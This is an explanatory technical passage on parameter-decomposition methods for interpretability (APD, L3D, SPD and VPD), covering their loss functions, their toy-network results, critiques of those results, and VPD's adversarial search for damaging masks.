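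Some mechanisms may also be spread across the architecture. Suppose a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a few neurons across several layers. A dictionary at one layer would capture only part of this mechanism, while a single direction in the space of all the network's weights can capture all of it. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that require the fact, but removing the direction should make no difference on other inputs.

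To get such a direction, we write out the entries of every weight matrix in one long list. A network with $N$ weights then becomes a vector $\theta^*$ with $N$ entries. A parameter component $P_c$ is another vector of the same length, so we can fold it back into a set of matrices and run it as a network in its own right. The components add up to the original:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_c$$

The components don't have to use separate weights. A network weight of 2 may be split into 3 in one component and −1 in another. Braun and colleagues suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" would then be a feature only if the network had a mechanism for that combination.

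### Three requirements

The components should be faithful, minimal and simple. Faithful means only that they sum to the original weights, which is less than mechanistic faithfulness requires. Minimal means that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input. Simple means that each component uses little computational machinery, which APD measures by rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single direction and writes a single direction, and a rank-two matrix can do this for two independent pairs of directions. Without the simplicity requirement, a single component equal to the whole network would be a trivial solution, because it sums to the original weights and no input needs more than one component.

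A less obvious false solution shows that a correct sum isn't enough. It consists of small expert networks, one for each task the original can do, and a last component that makes up the difference between their sum and $\theta^*$. The components sum exactly to $\theta^*$, and one expert is enough for each input. But the experts were trained separately and are unrelated to how the original works, so studying them would teach us nothing about it.

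Braun and colleagues exclude this case by requiring, as the later methods do, that unneeded components be removable in any combination and to any degree. If $s_c(x)$ is 1 for the components in use on input $x$ and 0 for the others, the condition is

$$f\Big(x \,\Big|\, \sum_c \gamma_c P_c\Big) \approx f(x \mid \theta^*) \quad \text{for all } \gamma_c \text{ between } s_c(x) \text{ and } 1$$

The experts fail this test because half removing the unneeded components leaves weights that are a mixture of unrelated networks. There are far too many combinations to try, so APD estimates which components matter using a method that takes less compute.

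### One training step

Each step begins by running the original network on a batch of inputs. A backward pass for each number in the output then gives the gradient, which says how that number would respond to a small change in each weight. Multiplying the gradient by a component, entry by entry, and adding up the results estimates how much the output would change if the component were gone. The component's attribution combines these estimates over all $d_L$ outputs:

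$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d_L}\sum_{o=1}^{d_L}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_o(x,\theta^*)}{\partial \theta_j}\,P_{c,j}\Big)^2}$$

APD keeps the components with the largest attributions, an average of $k$ per input over the batch, and adds them up to form a new set of weights, $\kappa(x)=\sum_c s_c(x)P_c$. A second forward pass runs the input through these weights alone. Training then adjusts the components to reduce

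$$L = L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta L_{\text{minimality}} + \alpha L_{\text{simplicity}}$$

$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \Big\|\theta^* - \sum_c P_c\Big\|_2^2, \qquad L_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x\mid\theta^*),\, f(x\mid\kappa(x))\big)$$

$$L_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^{p}$$

$D$ measures the distance between outputs, using squared error or KL divergence, for example. The $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of component $c$ in matrix $l$, and a matrix's rank is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. Rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. The sum of the singular values, each raised to a power $p$ (0.9 or 1 in the experiments), is a smooth substitute that pushes the smaller ones toward zero.

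The second pass makes the chosen components better at producing the output by themselves, which raises their attributions on similar inputs. Over many steps they specialise. APD treats the network's biases as a single component that is always on.

If only the output has to match, the components could compute it differently from the original network, as happened with end-to-end dictionaries. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also matched some of the hidden activations. They did not want to match all of them, because theory predicts that unused components add noise to the inputs to a nonlinear function, which the function then filters out. It is still unclear how much to match.

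### Counting in bits

Braun and colleagues derive the minimality and simplicity losses from the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the shortest description of some data is the best one. They want to describe which components influenced the output on a given input, and how strongly.

In the simplest case, every component is a rank-one piece of a single matrix. Let $C$ be the number of components and $\alpha$ the number of bits per attribution. A full list of attributions takes $C\alpha$ bits. If most are zero, listing only the active components is shorter. Each active component takes $\log_2 C$ bits to name and $\alpha$ bits for its attribution. With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 8$, the full list takes 8,192 bits, while a list of five active components takes 90.

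Now suppose that two rank-one pieces are always active together. As separate components they cost $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits each time. As one component of rank two they share a name and cost $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$, so merging them saves $\log_2 C$ bits. In general, an active component costs one name plus $\alpha$ for each unit of rank:

$$L_{\text{MDL}}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\|A_c(x)\|_0\Big(\log_2 C + \alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

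Here $\|A_c(x)\|_0$ is 1 if the component has any influence on the output and 0 otherwise. The names give an ideal version of the minimality loss, and the ranks give an ideal version of the simplicity loss.

The same formula covers pieces that are active together only some of the time. Take the inputs on which at least one of two rank-one pieces is active, and let $J$ be the share of those inputs on which both are. Merging saves a name when both are active, but it adds the cost of an unneeded rank when only one is. It shortens the description if

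$$J > \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \log_2 C}$$

With 1,024 components and $\alpha = 10$, two pieces should merge if they coincide on more than half of those inputs. The threshold is about 9% with $\alpha = 1$ and 90% with $\alpha = 90$.

At $\alpha = 0$, rank adds nothing to the description length, and no merge can make the description longer. All the components can merge into one, the original weight vector, and every network has a count of 1. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component becomes rank one. So $\alpha$ sets how finely we divide the network into parts, and looking for the shortest description doesn't determine what $\alpha$ should be.

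Penalizing rank is a choice. APD computes one attribution per component, whatever its rank, so one could argue for adding $\alpha$ only once per component. But then merging components would always lower the total penalty, and everything would collapse into one component at any $\alpha$.

The formula also barely penalizes the total number of components, because doubling $C$ adds only one bit per active component. In *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) raised this with Lee Sharkey, one of APD's designers. If one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, each uses only three, and Filan saw nothing in the training that would make the two sets overlap. Sharkey replied that the total should be small, and that training averages its updates over many inputs, which should favour shared components. Filan pointed out that this works only if the network has a true set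 of mechanisms for training to find. Sharkey was undecided about that and thought we might simply prefer the shortest explanation.

In practice, Braun and colleagues replace rank with the smooth substitute and tune the loss coefficients by hand, so the total loss is no longer a length in bits. Their simplicity coefficient ranges from 0.7 to 20 across the experiments, and they report that the loss coefficients significantly affect the outcome.

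### Toy networks with a known number of mechanisms

To see whether APD finds the right parts, Braun and colleagues applied it to small networks for which they believed they knew the answer.

| Toy network | Expected mechanisms | What APD recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features stored in 2 dimensions | 5 | All 5, about 11% too small |
| 40 features stored in 10 dimensions | 40 | All 40, about 6.5% too small |
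| 100 functions, 50 neurons in one layer | 100 | One component per function, some with part of a second |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons over two layers | 100 | Similar, but more components with two functions |
| 4 hand-coded functions, 10 neurons each | 4 | Approximately all 4, in a hand-picked run |

The first two networks reconstruct their input through a narrow layer, computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. When only feature $c$ is present, only column $c$ of $W$ affects the output, because the ReLU removes the slight interference with other features. The expected mechanisms are therefore the columns of $W$, each a rank-one matrix. APD's components closely matched the directions of these columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 in the smaller network and 0.996 in the larger. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most 2 components in the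 smaller network and 10 in the larger.

In the third network, each of 100 inputs $x_i$ should produce the output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$. The network has only 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions, so the functions have to share neurons. For each function, APD found a component that used the same neurons as the original network did. To check this, Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at random. The error rose only a little when they spared the components responsible for the inputs present, but it rose a lot when they removed those too. But the errors fell into two clusters, because some components also partly computed a second function.

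The hand-coded network was the hardest to decompose, and small changes in the settings led to very different results. Even in the run shown, some components had weights that the original lacks, and others were missing weights that had ended up in neighbouring components.

These experiments provide little evidence about capacity. Components often die during training, so the larger networks started with extra ones: 50 components for 40 features, 130 for 100 functions in one layer, and 200 for 100 functions in two layers. The researchers chose these modest surpluses knowing how many components they hoped to find.

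The expected number can also be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the one-layer network again with APD's successor, which replaces attributions with a learned causal importance. Both methods split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts. APD had also split the matrix leading out of them into 100 parts, but the newer method found a single rank-50 component that is used on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this more accurate and blame the earlier result on a poor choice of $k$. They hadn't been sure which answer to expect when they first studied the network.

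They also tested the argument about linear maps by inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, in the middle of the superposition networks. A good decomposition should treat this matrix as one unit however many components are available. The successor did this, but APD did not, so APD itself provides no experimental support for the argument that weight decomposition avoids feature splitting.

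### Did 50 neurons compute 100 functions?

The one-layer network was supposed to show that APD can separate a network's computations even when they outnumber its neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* disputes that this network performs more computations than it has neurons.

The problem is that the network in effect has a second, unintended task. Each of the 100 inputs has a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and the network reads its outputs off the same directions. These directions are only nearly perpendicular, so a little of every input leaks into every output. The neurons can lower the error by correcting for this leak as well as by computing ReLU functions.

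*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* separates the two tasks. The network does better than one that handles only 50 of the functions, but this advantage grows with the size of the leak and vanishes without it. The neurons' directions also lie mostly in a 50-dimensional space that the leak determines. It seems, then, that the network does well by exploiting the leak, not by fitting 100 functions into 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues themselves suspected that the network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, and chose the term "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

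Removing one of APD's components still mainly affects one input's output, as the removal test showed. But the criticism takes away the reason for calling 100 the right answer. That number came from the design of the task, and if the network solves a different task, its mechanisms may be different too. The same doubt applies to the two-layer network, which has the same kind of embedding.

APD's remaining successes are on easier cases, because each weight in the superposition networks belongs to one mechanism and each neuron in the hand-coded network serves one function. So no experiment cleanly shows that APD can count mechanisms that share weights, as researchers expect them to in a language model.

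### What APD assumes before it counts

The researcher chooses $k$ before training, so the average number of components used per input is partly an assumption, as L0 is in a TopK dictionary. In the toy networks, Braun and colleagues could base this choice on known statistics. Each of 100 inputs was present 1% of the time, so one was active on average, and they set $k$ at 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active inputs than components to handle them. Some functions then spread over several components, because the method could usually activate more components than there were active inputs. With $k = 1$ this happened less, but more components performed two complete functions. Limiting each component to rank one in each matrix nearly solved both problems in the two-layer network, but that limit decides in advance how finely the network is divided. In a language model, nobody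 knows how many mechanisms a token needs, and a wrong choice of $k$ changes what the components contain as well as how many are active.

Attributions can also be misleading about which components matter, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and removing a component may be a large one. In an attention layer, the softmax function turns scores into shares that add up to one. If one earlier token has almost all of the share, a small change in its score has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. Removing the component that produced the score could still redirect the attention completely. APD would leave out this component even though the network depends on it. None of APD's toy networks contains attention, so this problem didn't appear in the experiments.

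APD's measure of simplicity is also biased. It adds up ranks matrix by matrix, so a mechanism spread over two layers can count as more complex than an equivalent one in a single layer. APD may therefore have more trouble finding mechanisms that span layers, which were one of the reasons for working with weights.

The most immediate obstacle is memory. Each component can be as large as the whole network, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of weights. GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights. One end-to-end dictionary at layer 6 has 22,000 alive latents, and giving the network that many full-size components would require storing about 2.7 trillion numbers.

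### Decomposing gradients instead

In April 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, published a related method, L3D, that decomposes gradients in place of the weights themselves. For each input, L3D picks a second input at random and measures how far apart the network's two outputs are. The gradient $g$ of that distance with respect to the weights is the direction in parameter space that changes it fastest. Training then resembles that of a TopK dictionary, with $g$ in place of an activation vector:

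$$L = \frac{\|g - V^{\text{out}}\Lambda V^{\text{in}} g\|_2}{\|g\|_2}$$

$V^{\text{in}}$ expresses the gradient in terms of a chosen number of low-rank directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. $\Lambda$ keeps the largest 10% of the values across the batch, and $V^{\text{out}}$ rebuilds the gradient from them.

L3D also recovered the five mechanisms of the small superposition network, though with a reconstruction error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues then built a network with 10 inputs and 5 hidden neurons in which every output mixes all the inputs, so the mechanisms have to share weights. L3D found one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4%. In another test, 30 inputs switched on and off in six groups of five, and L3D used six of the eight subnetworks it was given.

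The number in use was less stable in a network that squares five inputs. With three subnetworks, L3D covered three of the inputs. When Chrisman and colleagues raised the number of subnetworks to 10 and then 15, the error fell and only a few more subnetworks died, although each still handled a single input. This suggests that several subnetworks came to handle the same input. L3D doesn't require its subnetworks to add up to the original weights, so it lacks the constraint that is supposed to stop APD from splitting a mechanism.

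Because its subnetworks are low-rank, L3D could also be applied to parts of real models. Decomposing one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model into 100 subnetworks left an error of 40%. Many of the subnetworks were interpretable, including one active where the model predicts "you" after "Thank". In one block of an image classifier, the error was 23% and 40% of the subnetworks were dead. The remaining 60 or so can't be read as a count of the block's mechanisms, because Chrisman and colleagues chose the starting number and the ranks more or less arbitrarily and kept the 10% rule throughout. In the squaring network with five subnetworks, the same rule allowed an average of half a subnetwork per input.

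## Testing weight components by random ablation

APD requires the number of components an input uses to be set in advance, and it uses gradients to estimate which ones matter. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which replaces both the preset number and the gradient estimates with a direct test. SPD takes the components that are supposed to be unused on an input, turns each down by a random amount, and checks that the output stays the same.

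### Subcomponents and causal importance

SPD splits each weight matrix $W^l$ into $C$ rank-one subcomponents:

$$W^l \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads the direction $V_c^l$ and writes the direction $U_c^l$. The capacity $C$ can be larger than the rank of the matrix, so SPD can represent mechanisms in superposition. Subcomponents also take little memory. For a matrix of 3,072 by 768 weights, each needs 3,840 numbers, so 22,000 of them need about 84 million, far fewer than 22,000 of APD's full-size components would need.

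SPD splits a mechanism of higher rank, or one that spans several matrices, into several subcomponents that the network needs on the same inputs. SPD doesn't group these subcomponents itself.

Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c^l(x)$ between 0 and 1 on each input $x$. An importance of 0 means that we can remove the subcomponent completely, partly or not at all without changing the output. At 0.95 we can remove at most 5% of it, and at 1 we have to leave it alone. Measuring these values directly would take far too many trials, so SPD trains a tiny neural network for each subcomponent to predict them:

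$$g_c^l(x) = \mathrm{clamp}\big(\gamma_c^l(V_c^l \cdot a^l(x)),\,0,\,1\big)$$

Here $a^l(x)$ is the activation vector that enters the matrix in the original network, and $\gamma_c^l$ is the tiny network, which has one hidden layer of 16 neurons in most of the experiments. This network's input is a single number, the strength of the activation along the direction its subcomponent reads. The clamp replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. In training, it keeps a slight slope outside this range, because a flat function would give no gradient.

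A more powerful predictor would also be acceptable. In dictionary learning, a very complex encoder might compute a feature that the network itself doesn't represent. SPD is less exposed to this problem because a subcomponent's importance only limits how far it can be turned down, and doesn't set the strength at which it acts.

### One training step

Each step begins by running the original network on a batch of inputs and predicting the importances. SPD then draws a random number $r_c^l$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, and computes a mask:

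$$m_c^l = g_c^l(x) + \big(1-g_c^l(x)\big)\,r_c^l$$

The mask is always 1 if the importance is 1, and can be anything from 0 to 1 if the importance is 0. Multiplying each subcomponent by its mask and adding them up gives a new matrix, $W'^l(x,r) = \sum_c m_c^l\, U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top$. The network runs again with these new matrices, and training compares the new output with the original one.

There are four losses. The first requires the subcomponents to add up to the original weights, of which there are $N$ in total:

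$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l}\Big\|W^l-\sum_c U_c^l (V_c^l)^\top\Big\|_2^2$$

The second measures how much the random masks change the output. $D$ is again the distance between outputs, and $S$ is the number of random draws per step:

$$L_{\text{stochastic}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x\mid W'(x,r^{(s)})),\; f(x\mid W)\big)$$

One draw per step was enough in practice. Masking the whole network at once gives a noisy signal, though, so the third loss masks one of the $M$ matrices at a time and leaves the others intact:

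$$L_{\text{layerwise}} = \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{l=1}^{M}\sum_{s=1}^{S} D\big(f(x\mid W^1,\dots,W'^l(x,r^{l,(s)}),\dots,W^M),\; f(x\mid W)\big)$$

The last loss penalises importance:

$$L_{\text{importance}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{c}|g_c^l(x)|^p$$

The total loss is $L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}}$. Without the penalty, training could set every importance to 1, which would reproduce the output perfectly but not show which subcomponents the network needs. The penalty lowers the importances until random removal starts to change the output. The gradient then raises the importances that have fallen too far and turns the directions $U$ and $V$ so that more subcomponents can be removed.

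The power $p$ can be 2 in SPD, though this would be a bad choice for a dictionary because a squared penalty would reward splitting latents. Splitting a latent of strength 1 into two of strength 0.5 would lower the penalty from 1 to 0.5. SPD's penalty depends on how many subcomponents the network needs, whatever their size. If SPD splits a necessary subcomponent into two halves, the network needs both, so each has an importance of about 1 and the penalty rises from 1 to about 2.

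### What replaces k

SPD has no $k$ that fixes the number of active subcomponents in advance. A subcomponent counts as used if its importance stays above zero despite the penalty, so the number used can vary between inputs, for example from three to thirty.

The researcher still has to choose $\beta_3$. If unused parts had no effect on the output and training had no noise, any positive value would work. In a real network, unused parts contribute a little interference, so $\beta_3$ determines how large an effect has to be before a subcomponent counts as used. Bushnaq and colleagues found that $\beta_3$ needed much less precise tuning than $k$, but they still tuned it for each toy network, using values from 0.000005 to 0.003. One of their rules of thumb is to estimate how much interference the unused parts should produce and allow no more reconstruction error than that.

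SPD also drops APD's attributions and simplicity loss. APD trained only the components it selected for each input, so a component that the gradients wrongly ranked too low missed the training that might have corrected the mistake. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is usually partly on, so it keeps receiving gradients. APD's simplicity loss shrank components, which conflicted with the requirement that they add up to the original weights. SPD penalises only the importances, and a subcomponent can keep its full size at any importance.

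### Unused parts must be removable in any combination

Ideally, the output should stay the same for every possible choice of the random numbers:

$$f(x\mid W'(x,r)) \approx f(x\mid W) \quad\text{for all } r$$

APD requires that unused parts be removable in any combination and to any degree, and SPD tests this on a random sample of the combinations.

Suppose two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. If we only tested the removal of all unused parts at once, neither would count as used. Both count as used under the stricter condition, which can therefore give a higher count.

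By contrast, if two subcomponents are backups for each other, so that either can do the job, and having both on does no harm, then only one needs an importance of 1. It can be either one, so the choice affects which subcomponents count as used but not how many.

The condition also rules out a decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues describe in their 2026 paper. For every data point $x$, we invent a component $\theta_x$ that gives the right output on that input, $f(x\mid\theta_x)=f(x\mid\theta)$, and mark it as used only there. We then add one more component, never marked as used, equal to the original weights $\theta$ minus the sum of the others. The result is a lookup table of the data set. It uses one component per input and its components add up exactly to $\theta$, but we could write it without examining how the network works.

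The lookup table passes if we remove all the unused components at once or leave them all in, but it fails if we remove them only partly. If we add the component for a second data point, the weights become $\theta_{x_1}+\theta_{x_2}$, and there is no reason to expect that sum to give the right output on either input. Switching on half of the filler component causes a similar problem.

The same condition is what gives an alive count a clear meaning. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the sets of components used on two inputs. If unused parts are harmless in any combination, the two sets can be put together and the result still works on both inputs:

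$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\,\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)$$

and likewise for $x_2$. Continuing in this way, we can collect all the parts used anywhere in a data set and get a network that handles the whole data set. The alive count is then the number of parts in that network. In a lookup table, the collected parts are a pile of unrelated weights that generally fails on every input.

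### An example in two dimensions

For example, a layer might pass a two-dimensional vector on unchanged, so that $W$ is the identity matrix $I$. Suppose its inputs point at 0, 45, 90 or 135 degrees, equally often. A correct decomposition has two subcomponents, one for the horizontal part of the vector and one for the vertical part. Inputs along an axis need one of them and diagonal inputs need both, so an input needs 1.5 subcomponents on average.

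A false decomposition can get the average down to 1. It has a separate projection for each of the four directions, where a projection keeps the part of a vector along its direction and drops the rest. The four projections add up to twice the identity, so a remainder of $-I$ is needed to correct the total:

$$P_0 + P_{45} + P_{90} + P_{135} - I = I$$

On the input $(1,0)$, only $P_0$ is marked as used. The pieces contribute the following to the output:

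| Piece | Contribution on input (1, 0) | Marked as used |
|---|---|---|
| $P_0$ | (1, 0) | Yes |
| $P_{45}$ | (½, ½) | No |
| $P_{90}$ | (0, 0) | No |
| $P_{135}$ | (½, −½) | No |
| Remainder, $-I$ | (−1, 0) | No |

Removing all four unused pieces leaves $(1,0)$, which is correct. Keeping all of them also gives $(1,0)$, because the two diagonal projections and the remainder cancel. A test limited to these two cases would accept the false decomposition, which would have a lower importance penalty than the correct one.

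Now let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ be the masks on $P_{45}$, $P_{135}$ and the remainder. The error in the output is

$$e = \Big(\frac{r_1+r_2}{2}-r_3,\;\; \frac{r_1-r_2}{2}\Big)$$

A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. Both coordinates of the error average zero, with variances of 1/8 and 1/24, so the mean squared error is 1/6. The worst masks keep the remainder and remove both diagonal projections, or do the reverse. The squared error is then 1. (SPD would have to build the remainder from two rank-one subcomponents, but only the horizontal one affects this input, so the numbers are the same.)

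With the correct decomposition, the error is zero under every mask. Of these two solutions, the total loss is lower for the correct one unless $\beta_3$ is more than a third of $\beta_1+\beta_2$. Above that threshold the incorrect solution has the lower loss, a small example of the spurious splitting that strong penalties can cause.

Random masks catch this false decomposition but understate how wrong it is. With 22 projections instead of four and a remainder made of ten separate copies of $-I$, random masks give a mean squared error of about 1.7, while the worst masks give an error of 100. Random draws almost never come close to that worst case, and a later version of the method deliberately searches for damaging masks.

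### Results on toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on all four trained toy networks from the APD experiments and on three new, harder networks: the two superposition networks with an added identity matrix, and a three-layer network.

| Toy network | Expected mechanisms | SPD | APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | All 5, size within 1% | All 5, about 11% too small |
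| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | All 40, about 1% too large | All 40, about 6.5% too small |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with identity | 5, and one of rank 2 | As expected | Failed |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions, with identity | 40, and one of rank 10 | As expected, about 3% too large for the 40 | Failed |
| 100 functions, one layer | 100 on the input side, output side uncertain | 100, and one of rank 50 | 100 on each side |
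| 100 functions, two layers | 100, and one of rank 50 | As expected | About 100, some with two functions |
| 102 functions, three layers | 102, and one of rank 51 | As expected | Struggled beyond two layers |

In the smallest network, SPD started with 20 subcomponents. Five of them matched the five columns of the weight matrix, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. Training pushes surplus subcomponents toward zero because large ones would disturb the output when randomly switched on. For both plain superposition networks, the results held across random seeds, and SPD needed less tuning than APD.

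The identity matrix is there to test for feature splitting. In the smaller network, a transcoder could give each of the five features its own latent, but SPD used two subcomponents, the minimum for a matrix of rank two. The features in such a network typically point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Five projections, one along each of those directions, would add up to 2.5 times the identity, so they would need a remainder and fail like the four projections in the example. The two subcomponents have no meaning individually, since many other pairs would also add up to the identity. In the larger network, SPD used ten subcomponents for the identity and 40 for the features.

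In the one-layer network with 100 functions, SPD separated the functions more cleanly than APD. When a test input involved a single function, only the matching subcomponent of the input matrix became important. The 50 subcomponents of the output matrix tended to be important together, so Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as one component of rank 50. When the penalty controlled by $\beta_3$ was too weak, several input subcomponents were important for the same function.

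The count of 100 on the input side is weaker evidence than it looks, because SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents for each matrix in this network and could not have found more. The task is also fairly easy. The 100 inputs arrive along independent directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, so the input matrix can be split into 100 pieces, each of which gives exactly zero unless its own input is present. Such pieces pass every ablation test regardless of what the neurons do. The objection that this network may not really compute 100 functions therefore applies to SPD as much as to APD. The count of 50 on the output side is more informative, because SPD could have used 100 subcomponents there, as APD in effect did.

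SPD had more spare capacity in the deeper networks, starting with 400 subcomponents for the two-layer network and 500 for the three-layer one. Each function had subcomponents in the input matrices of all the layers, and a single output component also spanned the layers. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents connected functions to neurons slightly too strongly. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect poor settings. Both deeper networks' results were also sensitive to the random seed.

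### Counting when the answer is known

The toy results show that SPD can find the right number of components without being told how many are active, and can leave surplus capacity unused, which is more than APD achieved. These results support the idea that when a network has a clear set of mechanisms, that set is the best solution under these losses.

But the researchers knew which mechanisms to expect, so they could adjust $\beta_3$ until those appeared. They recommend using known mechanisms in this way. In a language model, for example, the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, should have one mechanism for each vocabulary entry. Another option is to insert an identity matrix into the model and check that SPD finds a single high-rank component. These checks can reveal a bad setting, but they can't confirm the component count for the rest of the model, where the mechanisms may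 be harder to separate.

They also knew which subcomponents belonged together, and grouping them lowers the count considerably. The one-layer network has 100 input subcomponents and 50 output subcomponents, which form 101 components. The two-layer network, with one input subcomponent per function in each layer, has 250 subcomponents and also 101 components. The three-layer network has 357 subcomponents and 103 components. The importance penalty applies before grouping, so a function spread over three layers is penalized three times as much as one that fits in a single layer. SPD therefore shares APD's bias against mechanisms that span layers.

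The importance predictor can also affect the count. In the original method, its only input is how strongly the current activation points along one direction. If a later layer cancels a subcomponent's effect, this input may not contain enough information to detect it, and the predictor may mark the subcomponent as used when it isn't needed.

The problem is worse in a transformer. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example of "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". The two occurrences of "bank" may matter to different degrees, but the original predictor would give them the same importance if their activations were the same. They added a small attention layer to the predictor so that it could use the rest of the text.

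With this change, they decomposed a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Its input contains a special token twice, once at a random position and once at the end, and the task is to repeat whatever followed the first occurrence. The first attention layer has to mark the token that comes after the special one, and the second has to copy that token to the end. SPD found one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which carries the copied token's identity. On average, about five of the 11 were active at the position of the token to be copied.

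Christensen and Smith expected the two-step structure, and their ablations support it. The count of 11 is harder to judge. Christensen and Smith suggest that a single direction can't distinguish 128 tokens, which explains why the count is more than one but not why it is 11. The output matched the original almost perfectly, with a reconstruction loss of 0.0001, but the first layer's attention pattern differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.385. This difference may be harmless, since only one position's attention in that layer matters for the task. They acknowledge that the true mechanisms are difficult to establish even in transformers this small, and that their evidence for faithfulness comes largely from ablations, the same kind of test SPD uses in training.

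## Testing weight components by worst-case ablation

Random masks were enough for SPD's toy networks, but a language model has thousands of subcomponents, and random masks almost never remove the combinations that do serious damage. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in May 2026, adds a search for these combinations. It was also the first method in this line of work to decompose a whole language model, apart from its embeddings.

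### Why random masks understate the worst error

Suppose that 10,000 unused subcomponents each shift one of the model's outputs by a small amount $\varepsilon$, half of them up and half down. With all of them on, the shifts cancel. With masks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the total shift averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\sqrt{10{,}000/12}$, or about $29\varepsilon$. But if the masks keep every upward shift and remove every downward one, the total is $5{,}000\varepsilon$, more than 170 times that standard deviation.

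Random masks also hardly ever test what happens when nearly all the unused subcomponents are off, which is what we have in mind when we say that a network needs only its used parts. The average of 10,000 uniform draws nearly always lies between 0.49 and 0.51, so the unused subcomponents are, on average, about half on. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a second decomposition with the same settings but without the adversarial search, the results were much worse, most of all when the unused subcomponents were nearly off.

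In practice, some error always remains under random masks, and its average over those masks is weak evidence about its maximum. None of this would matter if the error were exactly zero, because there would be no damage to add up.

### Searching for damaging masks

VPD keeps SPD's formula for the mask, $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $g$ is a subcomponent's causal importance. SPD draws $r$ at random. VPD also runs an optimiser, the adversary, that adjusts $r$ to make the output as wrong as possible:

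1. The original model and the masked model run on the same text, and the KL divergence between their outputs measures the damage.
2. A backward pass gives the gradient of that divergence with respect to every $r$.
3. The adversary moves each $r$ in the direction that increases the divergence, then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.
4. After a few rounds, the subcomponents and the network that predicts their importance train to reduce the divergence under the masks the adversary has found.

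The adversary cannot ablate a subcomponent with an importance of 1. If it finds a damaging combination of ablations, training can raise some of the importances or change the subcomponents themselves. The plain-language *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the company behind the method, describes the search as a stress test of both the importances and the subcomponents.

Starting a new search at every training step would take a lot of compute, so during training VPD carries the values of $r$ over from one batch to the next and updates them only three times per step. Each subcomponent has a separate value at each place in the batch, but the text in that place keeps changing, so the adversary can't tailor the value to a single text. The adversary could get stuck on masks that are only locally the worst, which would make the loss misleadingly low. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore start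 the search afresh on every batch, take more steps, and use the same values for all the texts in the batch.

### The five losses

The total loss is a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{VPD}} = \beta_1 L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{stochastic}} + \beta_3 L_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 L_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 L_{\Delta}$$

| Loss | Job | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Keep the output unchanged under the worst masks found | 0.5 |
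| Stochastic | Keep it unchanged under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance | Use as few subcomponents as possible on each token | 0.0002 |
| Frequency | Break up subcomponents that do several unrelated jobs | 0.0001 |
| Remainder ($\Delta$) | Make the subcomponents add up to the original weights | 10,000,000 |

Random masks remain useful because they keep training from stalling early and from sacrificing typical performance to defend against rare cases. Each draw now masks a random subset of the weight matrices, from one to all of them. This replaces SPD's layerwise loss, which needed a separate run for every matrix.

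SPD penalised the remainder, the difference between a weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. VPD also treats the remainder as an extra piece with a fixed importance of 0, which the adversary can remove or keep like any other piece. If the model still relied on something in the remainder, removing it would reveal that reliance.

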